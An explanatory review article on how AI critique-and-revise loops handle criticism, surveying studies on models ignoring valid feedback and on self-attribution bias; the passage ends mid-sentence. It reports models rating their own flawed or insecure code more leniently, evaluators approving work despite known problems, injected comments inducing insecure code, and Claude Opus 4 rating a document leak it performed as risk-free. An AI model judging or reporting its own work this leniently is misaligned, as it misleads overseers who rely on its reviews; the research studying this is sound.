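# When an AI system judges the criticism of its own work

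## Who decides which criticisms an AI system acts on?

Many AI systems built on large language models check their work before delivering it. One model writes a draft (a report, a proof, a piece of code), a critic points out faults, and the first model revises. The critic may be a second model, a person, or the same model under a different prompt. By 2026 this is a routine part of product engineering. For example, the coding agent described in *What's new with GitHub Copilot coding agent* (GitHub, 2026) reviews its own changes and applies the feedback before it asks a human to look.

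Critics make mistakes, so someone has to decide which objections warrant a change. Often the model that wrote the draft decides. This takes few extra resources, but the model can dismiss valid criticism of its own work.

The *generator* is the model that produces the work and usually revises it. The *critic* raises objections, and each objection to one aspect of the work is a *criticism*. The *adjudicator* is whoever decides whether a criticism requires action. In *self-adjudication*, the generator makes that decision about criticism of its own work. In *independent adjudication*, the decision is made by a party that neither produced the work nor raised the criticism.

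### The loop, step by step

Suppose a generator writes a short financial report for a charity. The table lists 60,000 for staff, 25,000 for rent and 15,000 for travel, which adds up to 100,000. The text underneath gives total spending as 110,000. The loop then runs like this:

1. **Draft.** The generator writes the report.
2. **Criticism.** The critic objects that the stated total does not match the table.
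3. **Ruling.** Someone decides whether the objection calls for a change.
4. **Revision.** The generator writes a new version.
5. **Stop.** Someone decides that the report is finished, or the loop goes back to step 2.

Step 3 is easy to miss because many systems fold it into step 4 with an instruction like "revise in light of this feedback". In *LLM Review* (2026), several AI agents write stories and comment on each other's drafts, and each agent goes straight from reading the comments to revising its own story. An agent working this way can follow a comment fully, partly or not at all, and the output is a "revised draft" in every case.

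The ruling and the revision should have separate names because they fail in different ways. The generator might accept that the total is wrong but change it to 105,000, another wrong figure. This is *uptake* (the criticism changed the next version) without *repair* (the fault is still there). Or it might wrongly conclude that the critic misread the table and leave the total at 110,000. The charity gets a wrong total either way, but the generator needs to revise better in the first case and rule better in the second.

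### Four things that can happen to a criticism

The critic might also object that the report leaves out travel costs. This objection is false, because travel is in the third row of the table. Each criticism is either valid or invalid, and the generator either acts on it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Acted on | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid:** "The total does not match the table." | The generator corrects the total to 100,000. | *Wrongful dismissal:* the report goes out with 110,000. |
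| **Invalid:** "The report leaves out travel costs." | *Wrongful acceptance:* the generator adds travel a second time, and a correct table becomes wrong. | The generator rightly leaves the table alone. |

A criticism is "valid" here if the fault it describes exists, even if that fault is trivial or not worth fixing.

GitHub records something close to the table's columns. Since August 2026, people who close a comment from its AI reviewer can give one of three reasons: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). This record of rulings is useful, but it can't fill in the table's rows, because "Incorrect" is the opinion of the person who closed the comment. A valid criticism marked "Incorrect" is a wrongful dismissal, and someone else has to check the comment to find it.

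### Three rules for the ruling

A system can require the generator to adopt every criticism, but this in effect lets the critic decide, and every mistake the critic makes then harms the work. Actual systems tend to require a revision of the whole draft instead. In the pipeline of *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer accepts or rejects a solution. If the reviewer rejects it, the model that wrote it must revise it once, and the revision becomes the final answer whether or not it is better. In *Artificial Organisations* (2026), the critic scores a draft from 0 to 100, and any draft below a threshold, typically 85, goes back to the writer. The critic in these designs can force a revision, but the generator still writes it and can ignore any particular criticism without saying so.

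Some designers relax the rule because they don't fully trust the critic. *CAF-Gen* (2026), a system that maps the structure of arguments, sorts its reviewer's feedback into "Errors", which block the draft, and "Suggestions", which don't. This was meant to stop the reviewer from rejecting sound interpretations just because they differed from its own. The reviewer's feedback was in fact debatable or too strict on several occasions.

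Alternatively, the generator chooses. *PEAR* (2026), a method for debate between AI agents, does this in the open: an agent that receives criticism must emit ACCEPT or REJECT for each item, and the system records the decisions. *LLM Review* leaves the same choice to the generator without asking for a verdict. The explicit version doesn't make the rulings any better, but it does let someone count them. (Even then the verdict and the revised answer come out of a single response, and an agent could accept a point and fail to act on it.)

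The remaining option is to let a third party decide. In *TriAdReview* (2026), a separate model judges the suggestions that the generator has rejected, and its decision is binding. The third party can also be a person. GitHub's update notice *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a change after which the agent acts on a comment only if someone with write access to the code addresses the agent directly. Others can still comment, but the person with write access decides which of their comments the agent should act on.

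### The power to stop

Whoever ends the loop holds a related power, since ending it dismisses every criticism still open.

In *CriticGEC* (2026), a system for correcting Chinese grammar, the critic decides which criticisms the system acts on. The loop between critic and generator continues until the critic sends a termination message or the rounds run out, so a later round can catch advice that the generator followed only in part. Any objection still unresolved when the rounds run out is not considered further.

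In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, the working model normally stops when it judges the work done. According to Anthropic's documentation, the /goal command gives that decision to a fresh model, which decides after each turn whether the user's condition is met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. This evaluator doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the working model has put into the conversation. There seems to be real demand for such checks. In a May 2026 article on the command, VentureBeat reported that many companies' agent pipelines fail because the model decides to stop too early.

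Giving the decision to a separate model doesn't ensure that valid criticisms are acted on. A March 2026 Anthropic engineering post on harness design for long-running applications describes a system in which a separate evaluator tested each stage of a program and could fail it on any one criterion. In early runs, the evaluator found legitimate problems but decided they weren't a big deal and approved the work. Making the evaluator more sceptical took several rounds of reading logs and rewriting its prompt, but the engineer still found this far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

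### Where these loops come from

In one of the early experiments, judging criticism was a separate task. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to answer questions about a text, criticise answers, judge whether a criticism of an answer is valid and helpful, and revise answers in light of a criticism. In one example, an answer places a story in a medieval kingdom. The criticism is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. This criticism is labelled "helpful", and the revised answer names the game, Minecraft.

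The main purpose was to help people find flaws, and they found about 50% more flaws when they saw the model's criticisms. The researchers also let the model revise its own answers. Revising with a criticism appeared to beat revising without one only if the model first generated several criticisms and kept the one it rated most helpful, though the results were somewhat noisy. The model could also keep its original answer if the new one looked worse, which was a sensible precaution because the set-up forced it to produce a criticism even of a perfect answer. When the researchers removed this option, small models did exceptionally badly, which is decent evidence against adopting every criticism. One model did all the tasks, so it was still judging criticism of its own work, but it did so in an explicit step.

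The next two methods dropped the step. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They had a model answer a provocative request, then asked it to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, and then to rewrite the answer to remove all harmful content. At least in the example they print, the rewrite request doesn't mention the criticism, which only appears above it in the conversation.

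The team found that the largest model "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms", yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, skipping the criticism and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well. Perhaps the model was good at discounting bad criticism, or perhaps it mostly ignored all criticism and followed the instruction to remove harmful content. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody recorded whether the model accepted or rejected each criticism.

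*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) turned the loop into a general method. A single model drafts, gives feedback and refines, with a separate prompt for each step. The refining prompt contains all earlier drafts and feedback, and the loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the paper's tests) or when the feedback indicates that nothing more is needed. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but barely changed on mathematics. ChatGPT's first answers to the mathematics problems were wrong about a quarter of the time, but its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

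The team also examined 35 failures by hand. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix, and in only 6% the refiner mishandled good feedback. In a third of the successes, the refiner fixed the problem even though the feedback was partly wrong. The refiner seems to have been deciding in some way which feedback to act on, and doing it fairly well. With critics this weak, the generator's handling of valid criticism was not yet the main problem.

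### What has changed by 2026

The biggest change is that criticism now usually relies on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code, a source the system looks up, or a solver's output. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, found this in almost every new system. Papers in which a model corrects itself without such a signal have become rare, after earlier work showed that models largely can't correct their own reasoning that way. A failed test is harder to dispute than a model's opinion, but somebody still has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong, and plenty of work, such as a literature review, has no test to run.

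Researchers also began to train critics for the loop. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had a generator produce five revisions from each criticism and a judge model compare each revision with the original draft. A revision scored 1 if the judge preferred it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge preferred the original, and the average became the critic's reward. The critics improved, often beating much larger untrained models. However, if the generator ignores a valid criticism and returns the same draft, the critic gets about the same reward as it would for saying nothing useful. The score therefore depends on whether this particular generator acted on the criticism as well as on whether the criticism was right.

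Later work judges the criticism separately from the revision. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses one judge to score the criticism without seeing the revision, and another to score whether the revision incorporates it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a system for mathematical proofs, adds a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the faults a verifier reports exist, since a verifier could otherwise earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Some work has therefore brought back the check on validity that Saunders and colleagues had in 2022. The check is not yet part of the standard description of the pattern. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), for example, gives it as generate, critique, revise, and names the source of feedback and the stopping condition as the critical design choices.

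### Why the ruling matters for oversight

People add critics to AI systems partly as a safeguard, but a correct warning protects no one if it doesn't change what the system does. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a study of models solving mathematics problems together, describes a case in which the reviewer proposed a corrected answer and the system submitted the earlier one unchanged. A log of that run would still show a review, so anyone counting reviews, or even correct reviews, would score it as a success. Researchers have measured how often corrections go unused in this way, and the results are not reassuring.

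GitHub reports that its AI reviewer has processed over 60 million reviews and that more than one in five code reviews on the site involve an agent. Until recently the reviewer could only comment. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators may let its approval count towards the approvals a proposed change needs before it is added to the code. The option is off by default, but when it is on, the AI's judgment that no serious problems remain can replace a person's.

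Dismissing a criticism can also have effects beyond the task at hand. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the revised answers, four for each of some 183,000 provocative prompts, and kept the revisions from every round. Each training example paired the original prompt with a revised answer and left out the criticism. If the model writing the revisions correctly noted that a piece of advice was dangerous but left it in, the fine-tuned model would learn to give that advice, and someone reading the training data couldn't tell that it had been criticized.

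## How often do models ignore criticism that is correct?

In the most detailed measurement so far, a model kept its wrong answer after two thirds of the correct warnings about it. When the researchers arranged copies of the same model differently, the wrong answer remained after only 6.5% of such warnings. The rate depends heavily on the system around the model. It also depends on what researchers count as ignoring criticism, and several published figures measure something else.

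### From detection to repair

A criticism improves the work only if the critic finds the fault (*detection*), the next version changes (*uptake*), and the change removes the fault (*repair*). Final accuracy doesn't show which of these steps failed. Suppose a system starts with 100 wrong answers and fixes ten of them. The critic may have found only ten faults, all of which the generator fixed. Or the critic may have found all 100, and the generator either changed only ten answers or changed all 100 and got 90 wrong again. A better critic would help only in the first case, where the critic missed faults.

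If we leave aside the faults that a generator happens to fix unprompted, the steps multiply:

*share of faults fixed = share detected × share of those that lead to a change × share of those changes that are right*

If a critic finds 90% of the faults and the generator acts on a third of what the critic finds, at most 30% of the faults will be fixed as a result.

### One model, two arrangements

For *Precise but Uncoupled*, a team based mostly at Argonne National Laboratory in the US gave 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems to copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. The team organised the copies in two ways.

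In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes the answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. The reviewer's comments appear in a separate advice field of the executor's prompt. In the shared discussion, three peers talk in a chat, and a poll of their confidence determines who speaks next. Once they have a candidate answer, each peer can approve it, reject it or propose a revision, and the group submits it only when all three approve. Each system can submit up to three answers per problem and gets a hint after each failed one.

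In the table, a "flag" is an objection that rejects an answer or sends it back.

| | Pipeline | Shared discussion | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic precision | 86.1% | 64.4% | All flagged answers |
| Faults detected | 75.4% | 87.2% | All wrong answers under review |
| Uptake: the next answer changed | 33.6% (1,766 of 5,253) | 93.5% (4,876 of 5,214) | Flags on wrong answers |
| Repair: the change was right | 15.1% | 30.6% | Changes after those flags |
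| Neglect: stayed the same and wrong | 48.8% | 26.2% | All wrong first answers |
| False alarms resisted | 92.1% | 70.8% | Flags on right answers |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% | All 4,181 problems |

The pipeline solved fewer problems than the discussion, even though its critic was more precise. Across the benchmark's four well-populated hard tiers, uptake stayed between 32% and 37% in the pipeline and between 93% and 96% in the discussion, so a few very hard questions don't explain the difference.

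Multiplying uptake by repair gives the share of correctly flagged answers that the system fixed, which was 5.1% in the pipeline and 28.6% in the discussion. The discussion's share was 5.6 times as high, with uptake accounting for a factor of 2.8 and repair for a factor of 2.0. Ignored criticism therefore explains more of the difference, but the pipeline was also half as likely to get the answer right when it did make a change. If it had acted on 93.5% of the flags, as the discussion did, with its usual rate of repair, it would have fixed about 14% of the flagged answers, still half the discussion's share.

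When models often acted on criticism, they mostly failed at a later step instead of avoiding failure. In the discussion, 48.1% of wrong first answers changed but were still wrong, while 26.2% never changed.

### What the percentages count

The paper's appendix defines these quantities precisely, and some of them are not what their names suggest.

The researchers call a flag "useful" if the flagged answer was wrong, but they didn't check whether the reviewer had found the actual mistake. If the reviewer objects to a correct sign in line three, but the answer is wrong because of line seven, the flag still counts as useful. The criticism is invalid, so an executor that ignores it hasn't misjudged it. The 5,253 useful flags therefore probably include an unknown number of invalid criticisms.

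"Uptake" means that the final answer changed, so an executor that reworked the whole derivation in response to the objection but arrived at the same wrong number counts as having ignored it. Formatting has little effect on the measure. The team recounted with a stricter comparison of answers and got identical rates, and allowing for mathematical equivalence moved the pipeline's figure only from 33.6% to 34.0%.

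One appendix table describes the neglect rate as a share of the wrong answers that the reviewer had flagged, but the formula divides by all wrong first answers, flagged or not. The reported rate of 48.8% therefore includes answers that the reviewer had approved, where there was no criticism to neglect. The better measure of how often the system ignored correct criticism is the share of useful flags that led to no change, which was 66.4%.

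"Resisted" is also slightly off. It means that the answer was right at the end of the review, whether or not it changed along the way. After a false alarm, the next answer changed in about 20% of cases in the pipeline and 65% in the discussion. Many of the false alarms that the discussion "resisted" must then have changed a right answer that the group later restored, or at least rewrote in another form. (The pipeline's habit of leaving answers alone does protect it from bad criticism, which is a real benefit.)

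In the pipeline, 11.0% of all wrong first answers ended up right, but only 5.1% of the flagged ones did, which would mean that wrong answers did better when the reviewer didn't object to them. The most likely explanation is that the hardest problems weigh more in the second figure, because a hard problem can go through three attempts and collect several flags.

### A warning that came too late

The researchers print the log of the earlier case in which the system submitted its old answer despite a proposed correction. The case is more complicated than a model ignoring criticism. The problem asks for the largest starting value at which a sequence stays bounded. The executor answered 1. The reviewer objected that some values slightly above 1 also work, which is true, and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹) instead. The system submitted 1 and failed.

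The right answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰. The criticism was valid, but the reviewer's value is also too small, by a tiny margin, so the system would have failed even if it had copied that value.

It was also the reviewer's second objection. The pipeline allows two rounds per attempt, and the log shows the submission directly after this objection, so the executor apparently had no turn left to respond. If the uptake figure includes flags like this one, some of the 3,487 unchanged answers result from the round limit rather than any judgment by the executor. The limit can't fully explain the pipeline's weaker results, since a variant with a larger review budget solved 86.3% of the problems, only about one percentage point more.

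### Why compulsory acknowledgement backfired

An obvious remedy is to make the executor respond to the criticism, and the team tried this on all 4,181 problems. The executor had to begin its reply with "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted", finish that sentence, and then give its revised answer. The rest of the pipeline stayed the same.

Neglect rose from 48.8% to 79.2%. Uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5% according to the main text, or to 20.0% according to an appendix table. The share of problems solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%.

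The researchers' explanation is that the new sentence made it easy for the executor to satisfy the instruction by restating the objection, and then repeat its old answer. That seems plausible, but it doesn't quite explain why neglect got so much worse, since an executor that ignores the criticism and adds a polite sentence should do about as badly as before. Perhaps the sentence replaced some revision that would otherwise have happened. The experiment covers one wording in one pipeline, and the team doesn't conclude that every form of acknowledgement must fail. It didn't test requiring the executor to accept or reject each point with reasons.

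The team also tried putting the reviewer's comments directly into the executor's main working context, next to the current answer. This raised the share of problems solved to 86.3%, and the researchers take it as a sign that more direct delivery makes a model likelier to act on criticism. The uptake rates give this only mixed support. Uptake was higher than with compulsory acknowledgement (24.7% against 20.0%) but lower than in the original pipeline, and neglect was 69.8%, well above the original 48.8%. The team responds that each design produces its own set of flagged answers, so if direct delivery settles the easy cases early, the remaining flags concern harder ones. That may be true, but then uptake rates from different designs are hard to compare in general. The main finding probably still holds, because only an extraordinary difference in difficulty could produce a gap as large as 33.6%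 against 93.5%, but a gap of nine points could easily come from a difference in difficulty alone.

### What the comparison can't isolate

The two arrangements differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. The discussion has three peers instead of the pipeline's separate roles. It also has more rounds, a shared history, different prompts, and a rule that everyone must approve. The researchers state clearly that they are comparing whole designs.

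One of these differences is who decides whether criticism changes the answer. In the pipeline, the executor writes the next answer and can keep the old one. In the discussion, a peer who objects can propose a new answer, and the system can adopt it as the group's current candidate. In another printed log, one peer proposes a set of numbers up to 1,024, a second peer corrects the upper end to 1,022, and the system replaces the answer before the next vote, without the first peer having to accept the correction. Part of the 93.5% therefore reflects the fact that a model no longer decides whether its own answer stands, so the figure doesn't show that models become more willing to accept criticism in a discussion.

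Acting on most useful criticism doesn't guarantee better results either. The team repeated the comparison on 835 of the problems with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google. The pipeline acted on only 9.2% of useful flags and the discussion on 74.2%, but this time the pipeline solved more problems (65.6% versus 58.7%).

### When the critic has the answer key

The executor may have had good reason to distrust its reviewer, which was another copy of the same model. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which models had much less reason to distrust the feedback. GPT-4.1 mini wrote it with access to the correct answer, and to a full worked solution where one existed. The feedback was meant to explain what was wrong without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it slipped through. The model under test then tried again, up to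 ten times, with access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

The team tested Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, on nine tasks ranging from trivia to competition mathematics. For each task they estimated a ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback, allowing for some of the feedback being faulty. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off below the ceiling. Even the best models ended 15–25% short of it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

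The models used the content of the feedback. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But on multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told those were wrong, when eliminating them would have worked better.

The researchers had another model, o4-mini, sort the two Claude versions' remaining errors on four of the tasks by cause. Between 62.8% and 100% of them were classed as "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was sound and the model failed to incorporate it. Human annotators agreed with the sorting 96% of the time. Despite its name, the category also covers cases where a model tries to follow the feedback and can't. On one of the nine tasks, multiplication under unfamiliar rules where digits behave as if in base 16, no model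 got above 20% after ten attempts. A model that can't do this arithmetic would keep getting it wrong even if it accepted good feedback.

### Do stronger models do better?

The models in that experiment date from late 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones exist now. Nobody seems to have repeated the exact experiment on the strongest models of late 2026, but several related tests give some idea of how often they ignore correct criticism.

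*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) is the closest match to this question. A teacher model gave GPT-5 and three sizes of Gemini 2.5 feedback over several turns on hard mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. All four models made limited use of the feedback. The larger Gemini models tended to do better than the smaller ones, and GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

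Results varied more between models on a planning puzzle in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025). With the right prompt and suggestive feedback, GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini solved at most 18%, and both did that well when the system only saved their progress and asked again, so most of their improvement seems to have come from the extra attempts. Under one of the prompts, more informative feedback made GPT-5-Thinking worse.

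*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) scores how models react when someone disputes their answer to a multiple-choice question. GPT-5-mini seemed willing to change its answers. In one scenario, it adopted the true answer whenever that answer appeared in the chat, and it scored zero for stubbornness. In another, it readily gave up its wrong answers but then did no better than chance. That willingness helps only if the model can recognise a better answer.

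The most recent and most encouraging result comes from *LEAF* (2026), in which language models control robots. The researchers gave each model one more try at tasks it had failed, with increasing amounts of information about the failure. When told the physical cause and left to work out their own recovery plan, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 14 of 15 retries (93.3%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 11 of 18 (61.1%). The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck for frontier models is finding the cause, and they attribute Sonnet's remaining failures to errors in carrying out the movements. The samples are small, and each retry used a fresh copy of the model, which might be less likely to stick to the failed plan than the copy that made it. Still, with a success rate of 93.3%, Opus can rarely have ignored a correct diagnosis in these retries.

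The newest models probably ignore a correct and specific diagnosis much less often than models from early 2025 did. There is less evidence about criticism that is correct but vague, or that comes from a critic with no better information than the generator.

### Changes that don't fix anything

Some results that look like ignored criticism are failures of repair. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied models that debated each other or reviewed their own answers, across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was wrong in 53–94% of cases. The paper counts any change of answer as "detection", which is uptake in the chain above, so the result is less like that of the Argonne pipeline than it sounds. The study involved no critic known to be right, and a model might have changed its answer because agents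 disagreed, because it was asked to review, or at random. The figures therefore measure how often revisions fail and can't show how often models dismiss valid criticism.

Some models changed their answers much more often than others. In debates on hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answer in 9.2% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.3%, although their initial accuracy was similar. Criticism that changes GPT-4.1's answer might well have no effect on Gemini's.

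Nilayam and colleagues infer that extra rounds can't improve expected accuracy as long as most changes are wrong. This doesn't follow. Replacing one wrong answer with another costs nothing in accuracy, so what matters is whether more wrong answers become right than right answers become wrong. In their own data, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes on AIME problems produced a wrong answer, and accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2% over the debate. (They attribute the gain largely to majority voting among the agents.)

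A model can act on criticism without judging whether it is correct. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, even when they were right. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It seems to have treated the feedback as an instruction to change its answer. Someone who measured only how often the model acted on criticism would rate it as responsive.

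### Agents that check their own work

In programming, the criticism often comes from a test that the generator runs itself. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten models on 89 command-line tasks, three times each. To find out whether a solution was already wrong before the agent checked it, they had three language models read each log and mark the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. One of the three, GLM-5.2, was also among the ten under study. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official test.

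In one example, the agent has to complete a computer-checked proof that addition is commutative. It writes a full proof, runs the compiler, gets an error on line 13, rewrites that step and compiles again successfully. The agents ran some check of this kind in 99.5% of cases, but on average the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of those. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time.

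Stronger models differ from weaker ones mainly in how often they repair the wrong solutions that their checks expose. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.6% of its wrong solutions, and it repaired 75.5% of those. The small model Qwen3.5-9B's checks exposed 69.8% of its wrong solutions, but it repaired only 23.7% of those. GPT-5.5's mistakes may be subtler and so harder to expose. Across the ten models, the correlation between repair rate and final accuracy was 0.98.

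The detection rate covers only the first round of checks, and agents often run more. GPT-5.5 went from 49% correct at its first complete solution to 79% at the end, but repairs of errors detected in the first round account for only about 19 of those 30 or so percentage points. Later checks presumably caught much of the rest. An error also counts as detected if the evidence appears on the screen, even when the agent initially fails to notice it. The 49.4% figure therefore doesn't show whether the agent overlooked an unrepaired error, tried and failed to fix it, or decided to leave it.

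### Did any of the models decide to reject the criticism?

None of these experiments recorded such a decision. *Precise but Uncoupled* comes closest, because it follows individual flags and finds that the answer often stays the same, but the researchers can't tell whether the executor failed to take in the criticism or took it in and gave it less weight than its own reasoning. Jiang and colleagues report answers that stay wrong after good feedback, which include both unchanged answers and failed attempts at repair. Nilayam and colleagues' figures cover answers that did change, and Luo and colleagues' figures cover errors that survived for any reason.

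A model can also repeat an answer without having considered and rejected the criticism. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. After a call failed and the error message appeared in the transcript, every model became more likely to write exactly the same call again. The failed call became the model's top choice in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, whatever the message after it said. The models could sometimes read the error message, but the tendency to copy was stronger. Larger models may be less prone to this.

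A model can fail to pass on a correction even when the error wasn't its own. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false figures in a chain of four agents that produces financial reports. An automatic checker between the agents compared the figures with reference data and passed corrections along. It caught 266 of the false figures, and only one of its interventions was a false alarm. In 87 of the 266 cases, the false figure disappeared, but the next agent, which hadn't written it, didn't carry the correction forward, leaving a gap in the report. The researchers attribute this to poor instruction-following and suggest placing the correct value explicitly in the agent's context.

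The right fix depends on which of these failures occurred. If a model considered a valid objection and rejected it, having someone else judge the objection could help. An agent that loses the correction needs a better way of receiving it, and a model that accepts the correction but can't carry it out needs more ability or more specific advice. To measure wrongful dismissal directly, researchers would have to log an explicit verdict on each criticism, as the debate method PEAR does, and then independently check whether the criticism was valid.

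## Why would a model dismiss valid criticism of its own work?

The best-supported explanation is that models judge work more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own. Other causes probably contribute too. For example, a model may be unable to recognize a fault even after a critic describes it, or its training may have contained few examples of anyone correcting a mistake. Most experiments ask models to rate or correct work, and hardly any ask them to judge a critic's objection, so how much each cause contributes to wrongful dismissal is still partly guesswork.

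### Work that appears in the model's own turn

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models to see if they rate the same work differently when it appears in a user turn than in their own. They define *self-attribution bias* as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it.

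In one experiment, models wrote fixes for bugs in real software projects and then rated how correct the fixes were. The projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. In the baseline format, the fix appeared in the user's turn of a fresh conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it appeared as the model's earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model wrote the fix and rated it in a single response.

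In a fresh context, GPT-5's ratings of its own fixes separated working from failing code almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

This score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. If two working fixes are rated 7 and 9 and two failing ones are rated 3 and 5, all four pairs of a working and a failing fix are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If the failing fix rated 5 were rated 8 instead, it would rank above the working fix rated 7, and the AUROC would drop to 0.75.

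Adding two points to every rating would leave the order, and so the AUROC, unchanged. GPT-5 therefore didn't just become more generous across the board. Its ratings rose most for the code that was wrong, which is also the code that attracts valid criticism. And since it could tell the same fixes apart in a fresh context, it didn't lack the ability to recognise the bad ones. (0.99 is a remarkably high score for judging code by reading it, so other tasks will probably give less tidy numbers.)

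The bias also affects decisions. The researchers planted code comments that told the model to write something insecure, and kept the cases where it complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 after it had leaked the document itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently help.

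A model that rates its own draft highly would judge an objection to it less plausible, though this is an inference. A critic also supplies information that the model would otherwise have to find itself, which might offset some of the bias.

### Why a label does so little

Telling a model that it wrote a piece of code shifts its ratings much less than when the model actually wrote the code and the code appears in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure code in a fresh context and varied only whether it was attributed to the model itself, another model, or nobody. The average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The researchers infer that models recognise their own answers, but they don't settle how.

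Labels do have some effect on how models rate work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models rate sets of story ingredients, such as events and characters, that a model had picked from a fixed list. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had picked it. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

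The two results are similar in size relative to their scales. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of the range on a 0-to-10 scale. Both are small compared with a rating that drops from 9 to 0. There is also no right answer about which story ingredients are best, so a label has more room to influence that judgment than a judgment about a bug.

Labels can have large effects on tasks less similar to reviewing. In Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, GPT-4o sorted positive and negative words between the names "GPT" and "Gemini". It favoured GPT on 94% of the words when told that it was ChatGPT, and on 0.2% when told that it was Gemini. However, GPT-4o didn't grade anything it had written in this experiment.

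### Why tests on other models' work miss the bias

Developers often test an AI reviewer on a fixed set of examples from people or other models, because they can label the examples once and reuse them. Khullar and colleagues found that this can hide the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's fixes, even in the formats that presented the fixes as Claude's own. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that the format was harmless and then use it in a product where the model reviews its own code.

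Across pairs of models, ratings were inflated mostly when the same model wrote and judged the work. There were exceptions, including a set of prewritten computer-use scenarios in which ratings shifted even though the judging model hadn't taken the action. Still, testing how fairly a model treats criticism of its drafts requires drafts it has just written.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) shows that the effect can be hard to find with planted errors. Song put five errors into each of 30 documents, scripts and pieces of code that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had the same model review them. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a combined measure of how many errors it found and how many of its objections were real. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which isn't a significant difference. Reviewing a second time in the original session did worse, at 21.7%. The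 paper's first version claimed that a fresh session clearly beat all the alternatives, but that result came from one of three runs, and Song later excluded a different run whose records couldn't be verified. The planted errors weren't Claude's own mistakes, so this is a weak test of self-attribution, but it is a reason not to expect too much from a fresh session.

### The same error under another name

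A related experiment measures correction instead of rating. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed an identical error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and checked whether the model went on to reach the right result. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as:

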